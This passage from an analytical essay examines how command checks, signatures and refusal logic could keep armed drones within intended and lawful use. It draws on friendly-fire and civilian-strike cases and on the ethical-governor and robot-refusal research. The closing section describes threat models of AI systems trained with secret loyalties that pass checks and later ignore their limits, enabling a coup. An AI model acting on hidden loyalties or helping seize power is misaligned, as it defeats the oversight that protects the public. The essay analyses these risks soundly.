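Accidents are more likely to produce some of these versions than others. A rattling contact might produce ABABAB for as long as it rattles, so engineers avoid repeating or symmetrical sequences and use roughly equal numbers of As and Bs. Some strong links also lock after the first wrong event. Without the lock, random noise that produced ten sequences a second would produce the right one after about 19 days on average. The equipment between the operator and the weapon must not store the sequence, because a single fault could then send all of it.

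The sequence guards against accidents and isn't secret. Separate code locks stop unauthorised people. The sequence contains nothing about the target or the reason for the attack. An officer who has misread a warning screen sends the same sequence as one responding to a real attack, so a correct signal is strong evidence that the command was deliberate but no evidence that it was right.

An armed drone could use the same idea to keep a software fault from releasing a weapon. But a person chose to send each of the eight orders in the example mission, so a unique signal would stop at most order A, and only if the outsider didn't know the sequence.

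### Permitted actions and intended actions

Let P be the set of actions the mission parameters permit, and let I be the set of actions the commander would want if they knew all the relevant facts. An action can be in both sets, only one, or neither.

| | In I (wanted) | Not in I (unwanted) |
|---|---|---|
| In P (permitted) | A sound attack goes ahead | The dangerous gap, such as order G |
| Not in P (forbidden) | A useful act refused, such as attacking the right radar vehicle at 06:05 | A bad order refused, such as order D |

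Planners can shrink the dangerous gap by tightening P, but they usually lose some useful acts too. Suppose the map of the mission area shows 30 isolated buildings, scattered at random, and an unlisted clinic has opened in one of them. The commander would want no attack within 500 m of it. A planner who doesn't know which building it is could add a rule that keeps attacks a certain distance from every building. If a radar vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and the sites already on the list are left aside, the rule has these effects:

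| Minimum distance from every building | Unwanted attack positions still permitted | Wanted attack positions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.3% of the area | 0% |
| 100 m | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 300 m | 0.7% | 13% |
| 500 m | 0% | 31% |

At 500 m the rule closes this gap, but it blocks about 24 harmless attacks for every dangerous one. A commander might accept that to protect a clinic. The real ratio is probably higher, because military vehicles tend to park near roads and buildings. A clinic in a tent isn't on the map, so even the strictest rule leaves part of the gap open.

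Some limits on a mission can be tightened with almost no loss, because the tighter limits forbid actions that hardly anyone would want. Four mistaken attacks by American forces illustrate both this kind of tightening and the kind that would also block useful actions. People gave or approved the orders in each attack, and none involved a drone that chose its own target.

| Attack | How it departed from intent | Would a parameter check have stopped it? |
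|---|---|---|
| Near Kandahar, 2001 | Wrong content | Yes, with a minimum distance from friendly troops |
| British Tornado jet, 2003 | Wrong for the purpose | No, the jet matched the stored rules |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Wrong building | Yes, by comparing the aim point with the protected sites |
| Minab school, 2026 | Wrong for the purpose | Probably not, because the records classed the site as military |

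### A new battery near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller north of Kandahar, in Afghanistan, used a handheld satellite receiver to find the coordinates of a Taliban position. The battery ran out and he replaced it. When the receiver restarted, it displayed its own location, and he passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber, according to the explanation a US defence official gave the following March. The satellite-guided bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

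The request was deliberate, came from the right person and was in the right format. A check digit would not have helped, because the receiver would have calculated it from the wrong location. Repeating the coordinates back to the controller would have confirmed only that they matched the ones he had sent.

Comparing the target with the controller's own position would have exposed the mistake, since the distance between them was practically zero. Troops in close fighting sometimes ask for fire near themselves, so a minimum distance of a kilometre would block attacks they want. But hardly anyone wants a 2,000-pound bomb within 100 m of their own position. A 100 m minimum would remove this mistake from P while blocking almost nothing in I.

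### A jet that matched the rules for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. A Patriot battery uses a radar and guided missiles to destroy aircraft and incoming missiles. According to the British inquiry's findings in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the battery misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions.

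The inquiry found several contributory causes. The Tornado's identification equipment, which replies to coded radio signals from friendly forces, had failed. FlightGlobal reported that it had probably lost power but seemed to the crew to be working. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, and its rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

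According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available, not on those this enemy was likely to fire. They therefore covered a wide range of speeds and flight paths, including those of a Tornado descending quickly towards its airfield.

The US military's own investigation concluded that the Patriot crew fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A parameter check would have compared the shot with those same rules and approved it. Narrower criteria might have saved the jet, but they would also have raised the chance of missing a real missile.

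In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol saw no reason for a Patriot ever to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force wasn't flying. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would have suited the war better than a general rule, but it wouldn't have saved the Tornado by itself, because the system had classified the jet as a missile.

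When nearly everything in the sky was friendly, failure to answer an identification query was also weak evidence that an object was an enemy. Suppose friendly aircraft make 10,000 flights past the batteries, their identification equipment fails unnoticed on one flight in 1,000, and the enemy fires two anti-radiation missiles. Ten of the 12 objects that don't answer would be friendly. The way an object flies can help distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft, but broad criteria ignore much of that information.

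On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew back to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). A third Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same campaign, so two of the 11 targets they hit were friendly. The Pentagon's advisers found that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and were puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

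### A hospital's coordinates at headquarters

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires heavy guns at it, attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had been looking for a government building that the Taliban had captured, about 400 m away.

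The gunship had moved further from the city because its crew believed someone had fired a missile at it. At that distance its sensors were less accurate, and the coordinates of the building led the crew to an open field. They searched for a building that matched the spoken description and settled on the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry, without the list of protected sites.

About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. Headquarters staff had access to the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, but didn't notice that the coordinates matched. Software could have made the comparison in a fraction of a second. It could also have flagged that the aim point was about 400 m from the building the crew had orders to attack.

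The example mission's 500 m rule would have stopped this attack, but it would also have forbidden an attack on the intended building. A 300 m rule would have stopped this attack and allowed the intended one. The planner would have found it difficult to choose between these distances in advance, and might not have known that the choice would matter.

### An old record in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Pentagon officials planned to hold back their investigation report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and it doesn't appear to have come out by early December. The American account therefore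 comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), those officials described a chain of small failures. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the school kept its military classification. It went into Maven with the other proposed targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff plan attacks.

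On this account, the strike would have passed a parameter check, because the stored record showed a military target at the approved location. A limit on the age of records might have stopped it, provided the record's date showed when someone last examined the site and not just when the file was last saved.

Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information. The officials could not explain why. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, so people seem to have been relying on a check that didn't yet exist.

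Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either, and had no part in the planning. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, cutting the team at Central Command from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have identified the school.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It found that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without properly verifying it. In its view, they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. These findings are compatible with an outdated record, but if commanders went ahead knowing they might hit a civilian building, a better database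 would not necessarily have stopped them.

### Why an order and a standard are not enough

Software could have caught the mistakes at Kandahar and Kunduz by comparing numbers that somebody already had. The Tornado and Minab cases are different, because the stored standard itself was wrong for the situation. They fit a general argument:

1. A command check compares a command with a stored standard, such as a key, a list of permissions or the mission parameters.
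2. People write the standard before they know every fact that will matter when the weapon acts.
3. The same command can be wanted in one situation and unwanted in another, while the standard stays the same.
4. So a check that uses only the command and the standard can't establish that the commander would want the result.

Suppose the crew gives the same attack order on Monday and Tuesday, with the same list of protected sites, but by Tuesday a clinic has opened beside the target. The check receives the same inputs on both days, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong on one of them. No program or person who saw only the order and the list could be right on both days.

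The argument also gives a minimum error rate. Let q be the probability that an attack is unwanted, given everything in the order and the standard. A check that accepts such orders is wrong with probability q, and one that rejects them is wrong with probability 1 − q, so no check of this kind can have an error rate below the smaller of the two. With five unlisted sites scattered at random in the example area, q is about 6 per cent, so the check would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time if it accepted the order and about 94 per cent of the time if it rejected it.

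The argument rules out proof but not good evidence, and a designer could fairly object that nobody needs certainty. If q is one in a million, an order that passes the check is very probably wanted. But q depends on facts outside the check. The Patriot's rules were much less reliable in a sky full of friendly aircraft than they would have been under heavy missile attack, and nothing in the rules could distinguish the two situations.

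The second and third premises are also weaker in some cases than in others. If a ship's crew switches on a defensive gun when a missile is ten seconds away, few relevant facts can change before the gun fires. An order to abort an attack is nearly always wanted when someone sends it. Command checks therefore work best for orders to stop and for attacks that soon follow a well-informed approval, and worst for a machine that is still following an old order when it enters a populated area.

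### Stating the purpose with the order

A commander can include the reason in an order, as armies already do: "Destroy the radar so that friendly aircraft can cross the valley at dawn." This helps when the reason no longer applies. If headquarters cancels the crossing and sends the drone that update, software that has linked the attack to the crossing can cancel the attack too. Without the link, somebody would have to remember to send a separate order to cancel the attack.

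But the stated purpose is another stored standard, written at the same time as the others, so premises 2 and 3 apply to it too. Under order G, destroying the radar would fully achieve the purpose of letting friendly aircraft cross the valley, even if the explosion damaged a clinic. Commanders usually state what they want to achieve and leave out most of what they want to avoid, because they expect subordinates to know it.

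A longer statement could include "without harming patients", but the drone would still need to find out that patients were there. Software that reasons from the purpose could also choose targets nobody approved. If the purpose is to let aircraft cross the valley, for example, it might attack a power station that supplies the radar. It is safer to let the software use the purpose to cancel actions that P permits than to add new ones.

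### Letting the drone ask

Asking the crew is a stronger answer to the argument, because their reply can contain facts that are in neither the order nor the standard. If the operator has just heard about the clinic on another radio, one question is enough to stop order G.

But something has to prompt the drone to ask, and order G clearly satisfies every stored limit. The drone could ask before every attack, but staff may then have very little time for each answer. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Even if several people share the work, that rate leaves little time for new research on each target.

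The person who answers must also have information the machine lacks. At Kunduz, the headquarters received the coordinates in time and had the right list, but nobody checked the coordinates against the list. Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional human rights commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation.

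The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns differ in emphasis. A 2005 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The British inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, according to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, but there the word meant that the battery was working without its normal communications, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Giving that crew more say would have done little without better information. The American task force partly agreed, since it criticised the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

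The wording of the question matters too. "Confirm attack?" invites a quick yes. "There are about 20 people at a building 60 m from the target, and no people appear there in yesterday's image. Attack?" gives the operator a fact to judge. The drone can ask the second question only if it has detected the people.

### Consulting sensors

Sensors can supply current facts without a person having to report them. In the Kandahar case, the receiver's own position was such a fact. A camera may detect ambulances, a crowd or a new tent beside the radar vehicle. This information is outside the order and the stored standard, so the argument about command checks doesn't rule out using it.

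The Minab case partly supports this approach, because satellite images had shown signs of a school for years. Targeting experts have suggested that software could compare targets with public maps and send any mismatch to a person for review, NDTV reported. Palantir's new functions have found some anomalies, according to an anonymous source in the Los Angeles Times. There is no public figure for how many anomalies they miss or how many false alarms they raise.

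A public map would have been much more useful for a school that had been open for years than for a clinic that opened at 03:00. An enemy can also imitate the signs of a clinic to protect a radar, or hide the signs of a radar beside a clinic.

A correct detection doesn't tell the drone what the commander would want. Suppose the camera finds an ambulance 400 m from the radar vehicle. The ambulance may be parked at a clinic, passing through or broken down. The commander might cancel the attack, wait five minutes or choose a smaller weapon. A designer can write a rule in advance, such as "hold fire near any ambulance", but that rule is a new stored standard and will sometimes be wrong. Otherwise the drone has to send the image to someone who can decide. Sensors and questions therefore work better together than separately, because a detection gives the drone a reason to ask and a person can judge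 what the detection means.

### What happens to order G

Order G passes every check on the command. Whether the attack goes ahead depends on whether news of the clinic reaches the drone or its crew before the weapon leaves the rack.

If somebody reports the clinic and an updated list reaches the drone in time, the ordinary 500 m check blocks the attack, and the crew can't override it without authority to change the limit. If no report arrives but the camera detects signs of a clinic, the drone should hold fire and send the image to the crew, but if there is neither a report nor a detection, it fires.

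Suppose updates arrive in time for half of all new clinics. The camera detects signs of a clinic in 40 per cent of the remaining cases, and the crew calls off 90 per cent of those attacks. The drone would then attack 32 per cent of new clinics. Raising the share of timely updates from 50 to 80 per cent would cut that to about 13 per cent. A perfect camera with the original updates would cut it to 5 per cent, but none is available because some clinics look like ordinary houses. The practical improvements are therefore faster reports from people who know the area and a shorter wait between the last look at the target and the weapon's release.

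## Abuse of valid authority: genuine orders with an unlawful purpose

The officer who sends order H already knows that the radar vehicle's crew has surrendered, so better information wouldn't stop the order. The officer intends the attack, has the authority to order it, and keeps the order within all five mission parameters. If the drone reads the order back or asks about the people standing beside the vehicle with their hands up, the officer will confirm the order.

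Before ordering an attack on a village, an officer who can also rewrite the mission parameters could extend the mission area, add lorries to the permitted targets and delete the village clinic from the list of protected sites. The order would then pass every check against the new parameters.

The usual protection is to arrange the work so that nobody can complete the dangerous act alone. Nuclear forces have done this the longest.

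### Code locks, pairs and screening

A permissive action link is a code lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it. Before these locks existed, each American weapon was effectively under the control of one general. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where an unstable host government or Soviet troops might also seize them. Early locks used codes of three or four digits. The most recent type uses a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts.

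The armed forces resisted the locks for years because they feared losing their independence and being unable to use their weapons in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977. If he was right, the people the lock was meant to restrain had quietly made it useless. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, but that doesn't contradict Blair, since nobody has fired one in war.

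The two-person rule requires two authorised people for any critical step. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the code in a launch order with one in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. Both officers then turn keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to turn both. A crew in a second launch centre has to do the same. The Air Force also requires each member of a pair to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

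Screening reduces the chance that either member of the pair would misuse the weapon. The US Personnel Reliability Program examines the health and conduct of people before they work with nuclear weapons, and removes them if doubts arise later.

| Safeguard | Whom it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Someone who has the weapon but not the code | An unlawful order from whoever controls the code |
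| Two-person rule | One crew member acting alone | Two who conspire, or two who obey an unlawful order |
| Screening | People with known signs of unreliability | People who hide the signs, and leaders whom nobody screens |

None of these safeguards tests whether an order from the top of the chain of command is lawful. The launch crew checks that the order is authentic, and the US president can give it without anyone else's agreement. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The code locks strengthened the president's position by taking control away from generals who might have launched without an order but might also have refused one.

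### Two signatures for an armed drone

Engineers and auditors call the general principle separation of duties. For the example drone, it means the person who signs the mission parameters should not be able to send attack orders alone. The Portuguese Army prototype NC2S lacks this separation because a single commander's signature is enough for any permission.

Changes that loosen a limit, such as extending the area or deleting a protected site, should also need a second signature. One officer should be able to shrink the area or add a protected site alone, because the worst result is usually a missed attack.

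The drone has to check both signatures itself. If the ground control station counted them and sent only the result, an officer who controlled the station could make it report two signatures when there was one. Software updates need the same two-signature check, because an update can delete the rule that requires it. The keys also have to stay with different people, because a commander who keeps a subordinate's key card can provide both signatures alone.

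Records can discourage an officer who expects an investigation, though they can't stop an attack. A good record also protects crew members who objected. The drone should record every order, every change to its limits and the signatures on each, and send copies during the flight to an office that the officer giving the orders doesn't command. Each entry can include a SHA-256 value calculated from the entry before it. If somebody alters an entry, the values after it no longer match. If they recalculate those values to hide the change, the log still differs from the outside copy.

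### Any two of three

Requiring two particular officers to sign makes the drone depend on both being available. A two-of-three rule gives keys to three officers and accepts an order from any two of them. Suppose the three are the mission commander, a targeting officer at headquarters and a duty officer from another unit. Each is reachable 90 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to sign a given unlawful order. Each takes 60 seconds on average to reply, with the random variation of an exponential distribution. If the officers act independently, the results are:

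| Signatures required | Chance that enough officers would sign the unlawful order | Chance that enough are reachable | Average wait if all are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 1% | 90% | 60 s |
| Two named officers | 0.01% | 81% | 90 s |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 97% | 50 s |
| All three | 0.0001% | 73% | 110 s |

If each officer would sign with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three would sign is 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>3</sup>. The same formula gives availability when p is 0.9. Requiring any two of the three officers to sign gives higher availability than requiring one named officer, because the order can go ahead when one of them is asleep or out of contact. It still cuts the risk of abuse by a factor of about 34.

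The rule is slower than letting the mission commander act alone. If the commander writes the order and signs at once, the wait for either of the other officers to sign averages 30 seconds, during which a lorry at 36 km/h moves 300 m. Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for a person, because even a slow radio can send an extra signature in a fraction of a second.

The calculation depends heavily on the officers being independent of one another. If the commander wants an unlawful attack and each of the other two gives in to pressure 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them signs is 51 per cent, so the rule only about halves the risk. Jamming can also cut off all three officers at once. At least one officer should therefore come from a unit whose members don't depend on the commander for promotion, and should preferably use a different radio link from the others.

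The rule shouldn't apply to orders to stop. Any one of the three officers should be able to call off an attack, and at least one is reachable 99.9 per cent of the time in the example. The rule also can't apply to each shot from a ship's defensive gun, which may have ten seconds to hit a missile. Two officers could instead approve switching the gun on for a particular area and period.

### A governor for lethal force

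Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked with colleagues on a further obstacle inside the machine. With funding from the US Army, they built a prototype called the ethical governor, after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sits between the software that chooses the drone's actions and the equipment that carries them out. Before a weapon release, it goes through four steps:

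1. It checks that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks that the attack would break no active prohibition, such as the law of war's protection of hospitals.
3. It checks that at least one rule of engagement requires the attack.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would cause the least harm, and compares that harm with the target's military importance on a scale of 1 to 5.

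If any step fails, the governor blocks the weapon and reports the reason. Step 3 is unusually strict because the drone needs a positive instruction to carry out an attack, even one that is allowed.

The researchers demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

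These scenarios show that the logic works when its inputs are right. The weapon data and harm thresholds were hypothetical, and the researchers called accurate target identification a major assumption of their work. The program also has an instruction not to attack targets who have surrendered or are wounded, and to notify friendly forces to take them prisoner. That instruction would stop order H if the drone recognised the surrender, but neither scenario tested it.

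The design's two-key rule prevents one person from changing the stored law-of-war prohibitions, but operators can override individual constraints. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses the consequences of such overrides and describes a companion program that advises on responsibility before a mission. An officer who sent order H would want this kind of override, so using it should also require a second person.

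The journalist Paul Hyman reported that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review after the event, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design.

### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Arkin's governor tests the attack. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, start from the instruction and list five conditions that a robot should check before accepting one:

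- **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task.
- **Ability:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Timing:** it can do it now, given its other goals.
- **The speaker's role:** the speaker's position obliges the robot to obey.
- **Permissibility:** the task breaks no rule about acceptable conduct.

The condition on the speaker's role corresponds to authorisation and would stop order C, the steering order from a video station. Only the permissibility condition could stop order H. In the researchers' software, the robot adopts a goal if somebody with the right role wants it and no rule permits the robot to leave it undone. One rule permits the robot to leave a task undone whenever the task might harm somebody.

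In a demonstration, the software ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. When a person told it to walk forward near the edge of a surface, it refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the instruction, and the robot replied that walking was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it, the robot walked forward when told to.

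The robot dropped its objection because the speaker made a promise. That is sensible for a toy-sized robot with a helpful person beside it, but it would be a serious weakness in a weapon. The officer in order H could tell the drone that the surrendered crew had picked up their rifles again. The drone should therefore accept such a claim only with evidence from its own sensors or from someone other than the person giving the order.

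The safety rule also doesn't transfer directly to weapons, because a rule against any action that might harm somebody would forbid every attack on a crewed vehicle. To distinguish lawful from unlawful harm, the drone would need the law-of-war judgements that are hard to express as measurable limits.

Briggs and Scheutz described their demonstrations as proofs of concept and had not yet evaluated the software systematically. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a longer follow-up by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, argues that robots must be able to reject commands that would violate moral norms and could harm people.

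### Soldiers and machines that refuse

In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, an interviewer asked Briggs whether soldiers offer a model, since they are trained to obey but are also supposed to use judgement about illegal orders. He pointed to Arkin's research. The bar for refusal in the military is high, because service members must obey orders unless they are patently illegal, according to a Lawfare article about South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024.

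The president's declaration didn't meet all the legal requirements, but ordinary soldiers couldn't have known that that night, and the armed forces had no time for a legal review. Lawfare therefore considers it arguable that the law required the soldiers to continue their attack on the National Assembly. A drone that refused only patently illegal orders might have continued too. That rule works much better for order H, because killing people who have surrendered is one of the clearest war crimes.

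The case for machine refusal is strongest when a machine replaces a soldier. If an officer orders a human crew to shoot prisoners, each member has a legal duty to refuse, and some will. Replacing that crew with software that has no rule against obeying such an order removes a safeguard the law relies on. A mistaken refusal to fire also does less damage than most other mistakes a weapon can make.

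But a drone that wrongly refuses to attack a machine gun may leave soldiers to die under its fire. An enemy who learns the refusal rules can fake a surrender or paint a red cross on a lorry to avoid attack. Whoever writes the rules, perhaps a programmer at a private company, also gains a partial veto over the armed forces without holding any office. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum reflects the same concern by limiting companies' control over military AI.

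When unlawful orders are rare, software that screens for them will object mostly to lawful ones. Suppose one attack order in 1,000 is clearly unlawful, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but also objects to 2 per cent of lawful orders. Out of 100,000 orders, it would object to 90 unlawful ones and 1,998 lawful ones. Only about one objection in 23 would be justified, and crews would probably learn to dismiss the software's objections.

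These numbers are a reason not to give the software the final decision, but they are quite good support for letting it ask for a second opinion. The drone could hold fire and send its reason to an officer outside the sender's unit, who could then release the weapon with a second signature. This would delay only about 2 per cent of orders. If nobody answered, the drone would keep holding fire, except in a few defensive roles that commanders had approved beforehand. The drone could only withhold force and could not choose a different target.

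### Order H and the report of surrender

Requiring two of three signatures won't necessarily stop order H. The officer knows about the surrender, but the second signer may see only a radar vehicle of a permitted type and sign in good faith. The rule can prevent a crime only if the second signer knows the fact that makes the attack a crime.

Somebody usually knows that a crew has surrendered, because people surrender to somebody. The soldier who accepts the surrender could register the vehicle as protected, and the drone would add it to its list. The ordinary parameter check would then reject order H. Registering the protection would take one signature, but removing it would take two, so the officer couldn't delete the entry alone. A mistaken or false report could shield a working radar, so the entry should expire after perhaps an hour unless somebody renews it. It should also cover only the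 vehicle and its immediate surroundings, because the usual 500 m radius could shield other radars nearby.

If the crew surrendered by radio and only the officer heard them, the drone can detect the surrender only with its camera. Raised hands or a white flag might be enough for it to hold fire and refer the order to another officer. If the crew is still sitting in the vehicle, the camera may show no sign of surrender, in which case the attack goes ahead. The radio recording and the drone's log could then help prove in court what the officer knew.

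### When a seizure of power needs few people

Second signers and crews who refuse are useful only while leaders need them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could end that need:

1. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers.
2. Their ability to refuse spreads power through society.
3. AI systems could replace many of them and obey only one person or a small group.
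4. That person or group could then seize or keep power without the cooperation of the people who used to be necessary.

The argument concerns future systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It doesn't require them to replace a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

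Command checks can make this danger worse. Like nuclear code locks, they protect the top of the chain of command from everyone below it. They are designed to make weapons carry out properly signed orders and reject all others, which is what a head of state with the signing keys would need for a coup.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. Someone at an AI company could train a system to serve that person while appearing to serve the law, and the system could build the same loyalty into military software it helps develop. A drone running that software might pass every command check in peacetime and ignore its limits later.

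Their safeguards include audits for secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of AI activity and security against tampering by insiders. They also favour government oversight and terms of service that software enforces, because a leader can't remove these alone. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many other safeguards on the way to seizing power. A reader pointed out in a comment on their article that leaders might respond to the danger by installing allies as overseers, which would turn oversight into another means of control.

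In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson raised a technical doubt about his own argument. Building a hidden loyalty into all of a military's equipment may be too difficult, because armed forces will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than one, and they already look for foreign sabotage. It would be harder still if rival companies supplied different parts of the force. But this doubt applies mainly to a secret plot by a company, because a head of state can ask for loyal systems openly and justify this as respect for the chain of command.

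Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He thought countries that are already autocratic were at much greater risk, because their leaders start with more control.

A broader objection comes from research on military organisations. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to make ambitious automation difficult, and that armed forces that adopt AI will probably need more institutional procedures to make it work. If so, automated forces may still depend on many people who can refuse, such as the technicians who load and repair the drones. This is a good reason to doubt that armies will soon run without people, but it is less reassuring about a coup, because a capital city in peacetime is far more orderly than a battlefield. The streets are mapped,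 nobody is jamming the radios, and the operation may last only a night.

A drone is unlikely to recognise an unlawful seizure of power, given that the soldiers in Seoul couldn't be expected to recognise a defective declaration. But it can detect whether it is over its own country. Designers could require an additional signature from outside the armed forces, such as from a court or legislative committee, before armed drones release weapons on home territory. The rule would need an exception for air defence and a fast procedure in case of invasion. It would also fail if someone had secretly designed the software to evade it, or if the leader controlled the outside signers. But a leader who wanted to use the drones against parliament would first have to win over or replace people in another branch of government, which takes time and is hard to do unnoticed.
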